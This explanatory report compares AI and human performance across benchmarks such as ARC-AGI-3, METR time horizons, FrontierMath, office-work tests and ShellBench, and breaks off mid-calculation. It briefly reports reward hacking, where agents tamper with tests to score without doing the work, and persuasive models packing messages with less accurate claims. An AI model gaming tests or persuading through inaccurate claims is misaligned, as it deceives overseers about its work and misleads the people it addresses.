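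ARC Prize originally used the second-best human player as the baseline, but switched to the median because a single lucky choice could decide a player's score. Suppose the second-best player needed 10 actions to complete a level and the median player needed 14. A model that also needs 14 would score 51 percent under the old rule and 100 percent under the new one. ARC Prize says its scoring changes raised scores by only about half a percentage point, but the leading models scored below 1 percent at the time. For a model close to human level, the choice of baseline can determine whether it counts as matching humans.

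### One model, two scores

Astra scored 62.7 percent with ARC Prize's standard scaffold and 99.9 percent with the "Provider Adapter", the scaffold that keeps Astra's earlier reasoning. Both scores are from the same day in September 2026 and used the same weights.

ARC Prize at first barred special scaffolds from its official leaderboard because it thought a generally intelligent system should not need outside help designed for the task. Its early tests supported this rule. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that a scaffold from Duke University raised the score of an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, from 0 to 97.1 percent on a variant of one game but left it at 0 on another. The scaffold's designers had built in strategies that suited only some games, so the high score partly measured their ingenuity.

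That objection is much weaker against the Provider Adapter, which relies on general features that any developer can use. People also remember what they were thinking a moment ago, so a model that loses its earlier reasoning has a handicap the human players didn't have. ARC Prize still believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard scaffold, where the model has to decide what to write down. The 99.9 percent figure is the better measure of what AI systems can do, since anyone who wanted the games solved would leave the memory on. Measuring how much one model's weights have improved on another's requires testing both models with the same scaffold.

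Many reports of the launch mixed up the two. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* corrects the outlet's own coverage, which had compared Astra's 99.9 percent with 7.8 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol had used the standard scaffold, so the like-for-like comparison is 62.7 percent against 7.8, which is still about eight times as high. Sol also scored higher with a scaffold that preserved its reasoning and condensed its history, as OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes. The Decoder gives the resulting score as 38.3 percent. François Chollet, who designed the benchmark, told The Decoder that different settings for different companies are acceptable "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported".

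The choice of scaffold matters less once models score near the top of the scale with at least one scaffold. ARC Prize's *Results* reports that GPT-6.2 reached 100 percent in November but does not list the scaffold.

Tools raise a similar problem. When ARC Prize let Astra write and run its own code, it attributed the results to the model and its tools combined, because the human players had no code interpreter or even a scratch pad. That precaution is sensible in a study of learning, but an employer choosing between an agent and a programmer would let both use a computer, and the programmer might well use an AI model too. The human baseline would then be a person with AI help, which is harder to beat than a person alone if the help is useful.

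### What the work costs

Astra's 99.9 percent run cost $18,817, or about $342 for each of the 55 games in the test set. ARC Prize spent more, $26,098, on its 62.7 percent run. It paid its human players about $12.78 per game attempted. If they succeeded as often as on the public games, each solved game cost about $35, including the bonus. Astra therefore did better than the typical player but cost roughly ten times as much per solved game, although the games in its test set were harder than the public ones.

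METR, the nonprofit that studied Anthropic's research, has proposed a way to include cost in the comparison. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which a person and an AI agent would achieve the same improvement. METR tried it on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. It estimated that making training 1 percent faster takes about $2,500 of human labor, though it called this figure very uncertain. Six AI models had expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,300. A model at the top of that range would achieve more than a person on a budget of $1,000, but less on a budget of $10,000. The best of these models were GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. Newer ones may have higher horizons, but whether they outperform a person would still depend on the budget.

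### How reliability enters the time horizon

METR's better-known measure, the time horizon, starts with how long each task takes a skilled person. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the agent then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a logistic curve to its successes and failures. If a task takes a person $t$ minutes, the agent's estimated chance of success is

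$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(a-b\log_2 t)}}.$$

The number $a$ reflects the agent's overall ability, and $b$ determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The chance is 50 percent when $a - b\log_2 t = 0$. At 80 percent, the odds of success are four to one, and $a - b\log_2 t$ equals $\ln 4$. Solving each equation for $t$ gives the two horizons,

$$t_{50} = 2^{a/b}, \qquad t_{80} = 2^{(a-\ln 4)/b}.$$

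The first is longer than the second by a factor of $2^{(\ln 4)/b}$, which is about five when $b = 0.6$. The same method works for any success rate. For an agent with a 50 percent horizon of 16 hours and $b = 0.6$, the curve gives these values:

| Required success rate | Time horizon |
|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours |
| 80% | 3.2 hours |
| 95% | 32 minutes |
| 99% | 5 minutes |

The last row is a rough estimate because it assumes the curve keeps its shape far from the middle. METR doesn't publish 99 percent horizons. Measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could ruin the result.

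An agent's success rate can also vary widely between tasks of the same length, so a 50 percent horizon doesn't mean that it has an even chance on each task of that length. GPT-5 had a horizon of a little over two hours. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An employer who learned which tasks were in the first group could rely on GPT-5 for those.

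METR uses people mainly to measure how long each task takes. It averages the times of those who succeeded and leaves out those who failed, so the time horizon can't show whether an agent is more or less reliable than a person on the same task. Many people may also fail some of METR's hardest tasks, so a 50 percent success rate may not be as poor as it sounds.

### Objections to METR's measure

Nathan Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that even the task lengths are unreliable. METR's original study estimated the lengths of 97 of its tasks from 286 successful human attempts, or about three per task. Most of the people came from the professional networks of METR's staff. METR paid them by the hour, which gave them a reason to work slowly.

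METR did pay bonuses for speed, as Witkin acknowledges. The fastest person on a task received a bonus equal to the hourly rate multiplied by everyone's average time. Someone earning $80 an hour on a task that took four hours on average could gain $80 by taking an extra hour, but would lose the $320 bonus if that made someone else the fastest. Hourly pay therefore mainly gave a reason to work slowly to people who did not expect to win the bonus.

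METR says the people it times are skilled professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average. It agrees that its times are probably too long, but for a different reason. Its testers start each task without prior context, as a new employee or freelancer would.

If all the human times are too long by the same factor, the horizons are too long by that factor but still double at the same rate. Ballerano reports METR's early estimate that even a tenfold error would change the date at which AI reaches a given level by only about two years. This is a good defense of the trend, but it doesn't settle whether machines outperform people now, because a tenfold error could reverse the answer. It also assumes the error is about the same for short and long tasks. In the January 2026 version of the test, METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks that took eight hours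 or more and had estimated the rest.

Witkin's other main complaint is that the tasks are unrealistic. A program scores them, a single mistake is rarely fatal, and nothing changes while the agent is thinking. When METR's researchers rated their tasks for messiness, no model in the original study succeeded on more than 30 percent of the messier half. Witkin also found that about a third of the task families he could check had public solutions, which models might have memorized. METR accepts that real work is messier than its tasks, and has found that agents do substantially worse when their work is scored as a whole. It also says that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can automate all jobs.

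In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, objects mainly to the 50 percent bar. He considers unreliability the key problem with these systems and thinks a graph based on succeeding only half the time doesn't account for it. METR replies that the 50 and 80 percent horizons have grown at similar rates, but Marcus's objection is about the level reached, which is much lower at 80 percent. He also points out that a 16-hour horizon on software doesn't show that a model can do most things a person can do in 16 hours, such as watch a new two-hour film and discuss its plot sensibly.

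In an earlier article, *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus objects to using human time as a measure of difficulty at all. Adding up 10,000 numbers takes a person hours and a computer almost no time, whereas a person can recognize a friend's bad mood in a second. Within software, human time does predict how well agents will do, but only roughly. GPT-5 always succeeded on a third of the two-hour tasks and always failed on another third, so length is not all that matters.

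These measurements have also become less precise as models improved. By early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 could solve some of the hardest tasks, and its estimated horizon had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. METR's Joel Becker told Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, that adding or removing one task could have moved the estimate from about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20. Longer tasks would help, but timing one person on a single 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Choices in the analysis also matter more now. In March, METR (2026) corrected a modeling mistake, which lowered recent 50 percent horizons by up to 20 percent.

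On November 20, METR published a new assessment, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). These additions partly address both critics' objections to the tasks, and the models did prove weaker on work that required judgment.

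### What counts as most

People who agreed on who was better at each task could still disagree about what counts as "most". For example, a machine might do seven of an office's ten types of work better than the typical experienced employee. The shares of working time in this example are invented.

| Type of work | Share of working hours | Who does it better |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting letters | 8% | Machine |
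| Summarizing documents | 7% | Machine |
| Looking up regulations | 6% | Machine |
| Writing small programs | 6% | Machine |
| Checking accounts | 5% | Machine |
| Translating | 4% | Machine |
| Making charts | 4% | Machine |
| Negotiating with clients | 22% | Person |
| Training and supervising staff | 20% | Person |
| Choosing which projects to take on | 18% | Person |

The machine outperforms people at 70 percent of the types of work, but those types take up only 40 percent of the hours. It therefore outperforms people at most tasks if we count types of work, but not if we count hours. If the last three types also pay, say, twice the hourly wage of the others, the machine's share of the work by value is only 25 percent.

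Another weakness of counting types is that the result depends on how someone divides them. If the office manager splits negotiation into five types, such as prices, deadlines and complaints, the machine wins at seven out of 14 and no longer has a majority. Benchmarks have the same problem. A collection with 20 coding tests and one negotiation test will favor a system that codes well, even if the people who assembled it didn't mean to give coding 20 times the weight.

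Hours are harder to manipulate, but they change when people start using the machine. If the office hands over all seven types of work, the employees will spend all their time on the other three, and a new survey of their hours will show that the machine is better at none of their current work. A fair count by hours has to use the hours from before the office started using the machine.

### Four definitions

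A third option is to count mental abilities. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues do this in *A Definition of AGI* (2025), which defines AGI as matching or exceeding the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They divide cognition into ten areas, based on a long-established psychological theory of human abilities, and give each up to ten points. GPT-4 scored 27 out of 100 and GPT-5 scored 57:

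| Area | GPT-5's score out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Reading and writing | 10 |
| Mathematics | 10 |
| General knowledge | 9 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 7 |
| Hearing | 6 |
| Working memory | 4 |
| Retrieving memories accurately | 4 |
| Vision | 4 |
| Speed | 3 |
| Storing new long-term memories | 0 |

GPT-5 dates from August 2025 and is several generations old, so its scores are weak evidence about current models. They do show that the method of counting matters, since GPT-5 earned more than half the points but full marks in only two of the ten areas. The zero reflects GPT-5's frozen weights. Hendrycks and colleagues regard very long inputs and outside search tools as workarounds that can hide such gaps. By that standard, the notes a scaffold keeps would presumably earn few marks for memory, however much they help with the work.

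Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a scale instead of a single threshold in *Levels of AGI* (2023). A "Competent" AGI performs at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills. An "Expert" reaches the 90th percentile and a "Virtuoso" the 99th, while a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. The paper compares systems with people who have the relevant skill, so a test of English writing would use only adults fluent in English. The paper does not settle which tasks to include.

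The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and successful forecasters, uses a more demanding definition for its forecasts. A system must be better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Ballerano notes that OpenAI's charter requires systems to be highly autonomous as well as better than humans at most economically valuable work.

| Definition | Compared with | What the system must do | What it leaves out |
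|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Humans, not further specified | Outperform them at most economically valuable work | Unpaid work |
| *Levels of AGI*, "Competent" | Median skilled adult | Match them on most cognitive tasks | Physical tasks |
| *A Definition of AGI* | Well-educated adult | Match them in all ten areas | Movement and touch |
| Forecasting Research Institute | 90th-percentile professional | Beat them in every mainly non-physical occupation | Mainly physical occupations |

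Suppose all work were like the work in the invented office. If we count types of work, the office's machine would be a "Competent" AGI, provided it could also learn new skills. It would fail OpenAI's test whether we measure work by hours or by pay. It would also fail the Forecasting Research Institute's test, because a single occupation in which negotiation matters would rule it out. Its score under *A Definition of AGI* would depend on abilities we can't infer from the list of office work, but it could get at most 90 points if it couldn't store new memories.

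Three of the four definitions leave out most physical work, so a system without a body could meet them more easily. OpenAI's charter has no such exception. If physical jobs made up 40 percent of economically valuable work (another invented figure), a system that could do none of them would have to outperform people at more than five-sixths of the remaining work to reach a majority. The word "cognitive" in the original claim avoids this problem, but it also excludes much of the robot work Pratt had in mind.

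## Where machines already do better than people

AI systems have overtaken people most clearly on tasks whose answers are easy to check. A win means more when the system beat world-class specialists than when it beat members of the public. Some of the best-known scores involve no comparison with people.

### Mathematics

The International Mathematical Olympiad gives talented secondary-school students six problems over two days. In July 2025, a version of Google's Gemini called Deep Think scored 35 points out of 42, enough for a gold medal, which about 11 percent of the 630 contestants won. The olympiad's coordinators graded Deep Think's solutions. OpenAI announced the same score that week, but it chose the former medalists who graded its model's solutions, so the company is the only source for that result. Both systems outscored most contestants but failed to solve the sixth problem, and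 five students had perfect scores.

Google said that Deep Think used new reinforcement-learning methods and explored several lines of reasoning at once. Google also gave the system a collection of good solutions to other problems and some general hints. It did not publish how much each of these contributed.

Tier 4, the top level of Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark, consists of research-level problems written by professional mathematicians, with answers that a program can check. When Epoch launched the tier in July 2025 with 50 problems, the best system solved about 5 percent. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a corrected set of 43, missing one problem. It then solved the only remaining problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

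Epoch had corrected the set in June because it found errors in 42 percent of all FrontierMath problems. A wrong answer key penalizes a correct solution, so some early scores were probably too low. But these errors can't explain most of the rise, because even if 42 percent of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to get right, a perfect system would still have scored 58 percent.

Contamination is another concern, because OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has had access to many of its problems and solutions. Epoch kept some back as a check. Astra missed only one problem in the whole set, so it must have missed at most one of those.

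Tier 4 has no human baseline. The closest comparison is a 2025 Epoch contest in which eight teams, about 40 people in total, spent four and a half hours on 23 easier FrontierMath problems. The average team solved 19 percent, and 35 percent of the problems were solved by at least one team. OpenAI's o4-mini, a small model even then, solved 22 percent. No mathematician could be expected to solve nearly all of Tier 4 in an afternoon, since the problems come from many specialties. A specialist with several weeks for one problem would be much harder to beat, but Epoch has not tested that.

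Thezvi's *AI #196* claims that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge recently proved the Riemann hypothesis, a previously unsolved conjecture from 1859 that has important consequences for how prime numbers are distributed. The claimed proof is written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every logical step. The first version had 17.4 million lines, and Anthropic has since used Claude to cut it to 76,000.

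Lean removes most of the usual doubt about long proofs. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the Riemann hypothesis and that the proof adds no extra assumptions, but that is far easier than reading 76,000 lines. If the proof holds up, it will be stronger evidence of ability than any score on a test with known answers. But a mathematician worked on it with Claude, so it can't show what Claude would have done alone.

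### Programming contests and a flawed benchmark

At the International Collegiate Programming Contest finals in September 2025, teams of three university students had five hours to solve 12 problems. The best team solved 11. OpenAI's system, which competed in a separate track with the same time limit and judging, solved all 12, while Google's solved 10. OpenAI used GPT-5 and an unreleased experimental model, and has not disclosed how much computing power they used. Both companies have released much stronger models since then.

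Contest problems are short and self-contained. The 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified look more like ordinary work, and scores on them rose from 60 percent to nearly 100 percent in a year, according to The Decoder's *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress, growing safety concerns* (2026). These scores may overstate what the systems can do.

In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems from a coding benchmark that its models often failed. At least 59.4 percent of them, or about 82 problems, had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. Those problems make up about 16 percent of the whole benchmark, so a programmer who wrote correct code without knowing the tests might score as low as 84 percent.

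A score near 100 percent therefore means that a model passed many tests that a correct solution could fail. It may have guessed the form of solution the tests required, or the problems may have been in its training data. The audit found that leading models had been trained on some of them. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark no longer measured coding ability well, and in September Epoch rated it "Flawed".

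### METR's longer tasks

METR's time horizon covers software work that takes much longer than a contest problem. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Models soon became too capable for the larger set as well, and by May METR was warning that horizons above 16 hours were unreliable.

The November update by Kinniment and colleagues, which added much longer tasks, puts the horizon's doubling time at about 3.6 months, compared with the four months that Newsroom America gives for the earlier plot. At the faster rate, the horizon grows tenfold in a year instead of eightfold.

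For most tasks in the earlier set, METR timed people who generally had the same instructions and tools as the agents, then took the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is $\sqrt{1 \times 4} = 2$ hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. The geometric mean stops one very slow person from dominating the result. Where METR lacked reliable times, it used experts' estimates or the times of people who were checking the task for faults. Estimates become harder to avoid as tasks get longer, because few people can spend weeks on a task just to be timed.

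METR runs each agent six times per task. Reviewers then check for reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high score without doing the work, for example by tampering with the test. When agents succeed without reward hacking, they are typically several times faster than the professionals, partly because they can often write a program in a single pass. The horizon measures only how long a task an agent can manage, not how fast the agent finishes it.

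### What moves METR's result

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an outside analysis, tests how much METR's figures depend on the way it handles human times. It varies METR's assumptions and recalculates both the horizons and their rate of growth.

| Change to the analysis | Effect on the horizons | Effect on the doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Treat human times as uncertain | Confidence intervals 14% wider | Less than 10% |
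| Make all human times wrong by the typical difference between people | 2.3 times longer or shorter | Less than 10% |
| Take account of people who failed | 28% to 47% longer | Less than 10% |

To illustrate the last row, suppose three people try a task. Two finish in two and three hours, and the third gives up after six. METR leaves out the third person and gives the task a length of about 2.4 hours, though a typical person would probably need longer. Correcting for this makes the tasks longer and raises the horizons. The testers' lack of context causes the opposite error by making METR's times too long, and nobody knows which error is larger.

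ErnestScribbler could not test one other possible bias, that METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people. If it did, their faster times would have made long tasks look shorter than they are, and the true horizons would have grown faster than METR's plot shows.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questioned METR's assumption that each doubling of the time a task takes people makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian dropped this assumption and used the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks to estimate how difficulty for AI rises with human time. It hardly rises between two and 30 minutes, but METR's assumption is close to correct above and below that range. A model can therefore go from a time horizon of three minutes to one of 30 with much less improvement than it needs to go from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

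In the figures Lee gives, the horizon rose from four minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, and then to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. It doubled every 6.3 months in the first period and every 3.4 months in the second. Most of the first rise took place in the range where longer tasks are barely harder, while all of the second took place above it, so progress sped up more than the doubling times suggest.

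Even if Opus 4.6's time horizon were five hours, the bottom of its wide confidence interval, the doubling time in the second period would be 4.8 months. The acceleration is much better established than any particular model's horizon.

### Puzzles and science questions

ARC-AGI-2, the predecessor of the ARC-AGI-3 games, is a set of puzzles that each show a few examples of one colored grid changing into another. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. ARC Prize tested more than 400 members of the public, who solved 60 percent on average, and kept only puzzles that at least two people had solved within two attempts. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8 percent in November 2026 at 50 cents per puzzle, according to ARC Prize figures that thezvi quotes. That is far above the average person's score, though people who pooled their best answers would have solved every puzzle. The same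 model scored 100 percent on ARC-AGI-3 with the richer scaffold and 70.3 percent with the standard one.

The usual science test is GPQA Diamond, which has 198 difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. In 2024, OpenAI gave it to people with doctorates in the relevant fields, who got about 70 percent right. The AI Index for 2026 reports that models now exceed the human baseline on questions of this kind, and GPT-6 Astra got 89 percent even when testers made it answer without written reasoning. The questions have been public since 2023, so some may have entered its training data.

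Answering such questions is only a small part of doing science. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, thezvi reports Anthropic's claim that Claude Fable 5.2 has gone further and solved two open problems in theoretical physics. Physicists will have to check the solutions, and we can't tell much from two successes without knowing how many problems the model tried.

Many of the newest models' scores compare them only with one another. When OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in November, it said the model had beaten Fable 5.2 by 5.5 percentage points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, at about 5 percent of the cost per task. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) notes that the two models ran at different reasoning settings and that Astra's score covered 122 tasks while Fable's covered 113. Either model could score higher on this test and still do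 worse than a competent employee. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried both on real tasks from Epoch's office, and neither met the standard Epoch expects of its staff.

### Hacking, forecasting and persuasion

The UK government's AI Security Institute grades hacking tasks by the experience a person would need to complete them. In December 2025, it reported that a model had completed expert-level tasks for the first time. These usually require more than ten years of experience. In May 2026, it found that newer models were ahead of its earlier trend. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical", the top level of the company's own scale for cyber capability. These results show that AI can do work that normally requires a skilled professional, but they don't directly compare AI with one.

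Forecasting offers a direct comparison, and contamination is much less of a problem because the answers don't exist yet when the questions are asked. ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, scores forecasts by their squared error. A forecaster who gives an event a probability $p$ gets

$$(p - o)^2,$$

where $o$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who says 80 percent gets 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, so low scores are good. In October 2025, after an adjustment for the difficulty of the questions, the best language model averaged 0.101. It was ahead of the general public but behind the superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of prediction, who averaged 0.081.

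These figures are more than a year old, and the best model at the time was GPT-4.5. The institute extrapolated that AI would catch up with the superforecasters around November 2026, with a wide margin of error. The evidence indicates that machines forecast better than ordinary people, but the 2025 result doesn't establish whether the best human forecasters are still ahead.

Machines have already beaten specialists at persuasion. The preprint *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., June 2026) reports that AI persuaded people more effectively than champion debaters did, and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. The donations are especially good evidence because people may say they have changed their minds without meaning it, but donating costs them money.

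An earlier study by Hackenburg and others examined what makes models persuasive, using 19 models and nearly 77,000 participants. Further training for persuasion increased the effect by up to 51 percent, and changing the instructions increased it by up to 27 percent. The most persuasive models filled their messages with factual claims, which tended to be less accurate. Part of the machines' advantage may therefore come from producing plausible claims quickly, whether or not they are true.

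### What produced the high scores

A high score could come from pretraining (the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text), reinforcement learning, extra computation on each question, the scaffold, or help from self-programming or other machines. Developers seldom publish the experiments that would separate their effects. OpenAI has not disclosed how much pretraining and reinforcement learning each contribute to Astra's scores, and neither has Anthropic for Fable 5.2.

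*Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* describes an outside experiment that isolates the computation a model does while writing out its reasoning. GPT-6 Astra had to answer immediately, without first working through the problem in text (called "chain of thought", or CoT). The table compares its results with those of GPT-5.5 under similar conditions.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
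| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| GPQA Diamond | 64% | 89% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 1% | 55% |
| Codeforces programming problems | 54% | 79% |
| Chess puzzles | 34% | 78% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| KenKen number puzzles | 3% | 15% |

Astra scored 55 percent on ARC-AGI-2 without time to reason, close to the 60 percent that the average person scored with time to think. Neither Astra nor GPT-5.5 could use extended reasoning or a scaffold, so Astra's improvement over GPT-5.5 must come mostly from its weights. Scores were low on sudoku and KenKen because those puzzles require many dependent steps, and a model that has to answer at once can do only a limited number of them in a single pass through its layers.

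The testers also added the numbers from 1 to 500 to each question, and Astra's score on competition mathematics rose by about 12 percentage points. The numbers contain no useful information, but the network performs calculations for every piece of text it reads, so it does more computation on a longer question. This can evidently help even when the model writes down nothing about the problem.

Better weights could come from either stage of training. OpenAI recently published a measure of the first stage, called perplexity, which thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, examines. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. If the model gave the $i$th of $N$ text fragments the probability $p_i$ before seeing it, then

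$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i\right).$$

A model that gives every correct fragment a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, as if it were choosing blindly among ten options each time.

On this measure, OpenAI's models hardly improved between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5.2 almost three years later, although the later model was far more capable. Thezvi infers that nearly all the progress in that period came from training done after pretraining and from the shift to reasoning models. This fits Epoch AI's finding that progress sped up when reasoning models appeared, and the large gains on verifiable tasks such as mathematics and programming. Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3, and GPT-6.2 is well ahead of GPT-5.2.

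OpenAI admits that these data come from only a small amount of text, and different ways of dividing text into fragments can distort comparisons between models. Still, the data suggest that the main cause of high scores has changed. Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning probably explain most of the gains up to late 2025, including the olympiad medals. Better pretraining has probably contributed to the gains since then, though nobody outside OpenAI can say how much.

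Scaffolds matter most on long tasks. The clearest example is ARC-AGI-3, where the same weights scored 70.3 percent with one scaffold and 100 percent with another. Marcus suspects that better scaffolds and tools such as code interpreters also account for much of the recent progress on METR's plot. METR chooses a suitable scaffold for each model before testing it, so its time horizons measure the model and scaffold together and can't show how much each contributed.

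The effect of self-programming is the hardest to isolate in these results. Astra and Fable 5.2 ran with frozen weights, and any help that earlier models gave in building them is part of the training that produced those weights. Measuring that help would require training a comparable model without it, and no developer has published such a comparison. The effect of sharing is also hard to isolate. Sharing makes training on this scale possible, but none of the scores shows a gain from released systems passing on what they have learned.

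## Which tasks remain hard, and whether gains carry over to them

Machines lead mostly on tasks whose answers a program can check, and developers have trained their models heavily on such tasks. The third premise also requires gains on other cognitive work. The best evidence on whether such gains occur comes from tasks that people have to grade by hand, tasks that take weeks, and ordinary skills such as telling the time.

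### Designing tests and rating arguments

*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that, in METR's November tests, GPT-6 Astra and other recent models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The models did worse on a few AI research tasks that require a lot of judgment, which Kinniment and colleagues also gave them.

In one of them, a model had to design a new test of AI systems that METR could use in its research, and METR's researchers scored the designs. A test can run without errors and still be worthless, because models can solve it by a shortcut or because it measures something nobody needs to know. A program can't easily detect either fault, so the designer has to foresee them.

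METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, Newsroom America reports. However, Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) says METR rated some newer models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar" at this kind of work, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Neither account defines the bar, but the two findings would contradict each other if it meant usefulness, so it is probably lower. Opus 5.5 may therefore design evaluations that are roughly passable but that no one would want to run.

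Neither account gives a human score on the same design task. Experienced researchers discard many of their own ideas for tests, so it would help to know how many of, say, 20 proposals by METR staff their colleagues would want to use.

On the other task, scoring philosophical arguments, models did worse than people. Philosophy has no answer key, so such a test normally uses human ratings as its standard. If a panel gives an argument an average of seven points out of ten, a model that gives it six does better than one that gives it two. The human baseline is how closely one person's ratings match everyone else's. This kind of test can show that a model is worse than people, but it is poorly suited to showing that a model is better, because a model that marked an argument down for a flaw the whole panel had missed would lose points.

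METR (2026) tested Opus 5.5 before the model's September release, using a dataset of rated arguments called Language Model Conceptual Argumentation. The November task may come from the same dataset. The pre-release task was one of five that METR ran during ten business days of access, and Anthropic had a chance to edit the published summary.

All the evidence on judgment therefore comes from a handful of tasks. In a remark Faisal quotes from MIT Technology Review, METR's Matt Putz says that work of this kind is "much harder to study, and especially to quantify". He expects trends in it to remain hard to establish. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist about to join the University of California, Berkeley, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that the models fell short on them.

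### Office projects and freelance jobs

Most professional work mixes checkable steps with judgment, and it has features that METR's original software tasks lacked. Witkin quotes METR's own list of differences, two of which are that its tasks involved no other agents to work with or compete against and seldom required careful use of a limited resource. An accountant's week usually involves both other people and limited resources. Marcus adds that a software engineer's real job may be to oversee projects that take months or years.

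The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI built the Remote Labor Index from 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The median project had taken a freelancer about 11 hours. An AI agent receives the client's brief and files. Human evaluators then compare its work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. In October 2025, the best agent, Manus, produced acceptable work on six of the 240 projects (2.5 percent). Common failures included damaged files, missing parts and amateurish quality.

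The human score is 100 percent because the index includes only projects that a professional had finished. A freelancer picked at random would do much worse across all the fields, since few architects can also animate a film. The agents in that study are more than a year old, so 2.5 percent is a baseline for measuring change and a poor guide to what today's models could do.

Agents' Last Exam is a 2026 Berkeley test on which OpenAI compared GPT-6.2 Astra with Fable 5.2. When the test first appeared, the leading agents completed about one task in four.

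AA-Briefcase, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, is the benchmark closest to long office work. Each of its 91 tasks is a project that would take weeks, built from thousands of files such as emails, chat threads, meeting transcripts and exported data. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that Claude Fable 5 did best but met every grading criterion on only 3 percent of tasks. Anthropic has since released Fable 5.1 and 5.2.

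| Test | What counts as success | Best result at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | A reasonable client would accept the work | 2.5% (Manus, October 2025) |
| Agents' Last Exam | The agent completes the task | About 25% (first report, 2026) |
| AA-Briefcase | The work meets every criterion | 3% (Claude Fable 5, 2026) |

The order of these scores is weak evidence of which kind of work is hardest, because the standards differ so much. Requiring a model to meet every criterion is especially strict. A model that met each of 20 independent criteria 84 percent of the time would meet all 20 on only 3 percent of tasks, though a manager might find most of its drafts usable. This strictness can't fully explain the low score on AA-Briefcase, since on 31 of the 91 tasks no model reached even 50 percent.

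The kind of failure also changes as models improve. Weaker models overlook relevant files or produce something unusable, according to The Decoder. Stronger ones meet the obvious requirements but miss details that emerge only when several sources are combined, such as a hypothetical email that changes a price still listed in a spreadsheet. The stronger models' mistakes are rarer but harder to find. Fable 5 cost just over $31 per task, far less than weeks of a professional's time, but how much a firm saves depends on how long an employee needs to find the flaws.

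### Doing the same job three times

ShellBench, a benchmark released in November 2026, tests whether AI agents can repeat a task they have done correctly once, as people usually can. Its designers drew on more than 10 million anonymized interactions with AI agents and modeled the tasks on a personal assistant's work, with emails, calendars, receipts, outdated information and phishing attempts. They ran every task three times under identical conditions.

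The most advanced agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta failed more than a third of their attempts at everyday tasks, according to UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts*, which relays a TechCrunch report. GPT-6 Astra scored highest, but it succeeded in all three runs on fewer than half of the tasks.

How bad this is for a user depends on whether the failures are random. Suppose an agent succeeds in 70 percent of attempts. If it always succeeds on the same 70 percent of tasks, its score for three successes in a row is also 70 percent, and its owner can learn which jobs to keep. If instead it has a 70 percent chance on every task, it succeeds three times in a row on only

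$$0.7^3 \approx 34\%$$

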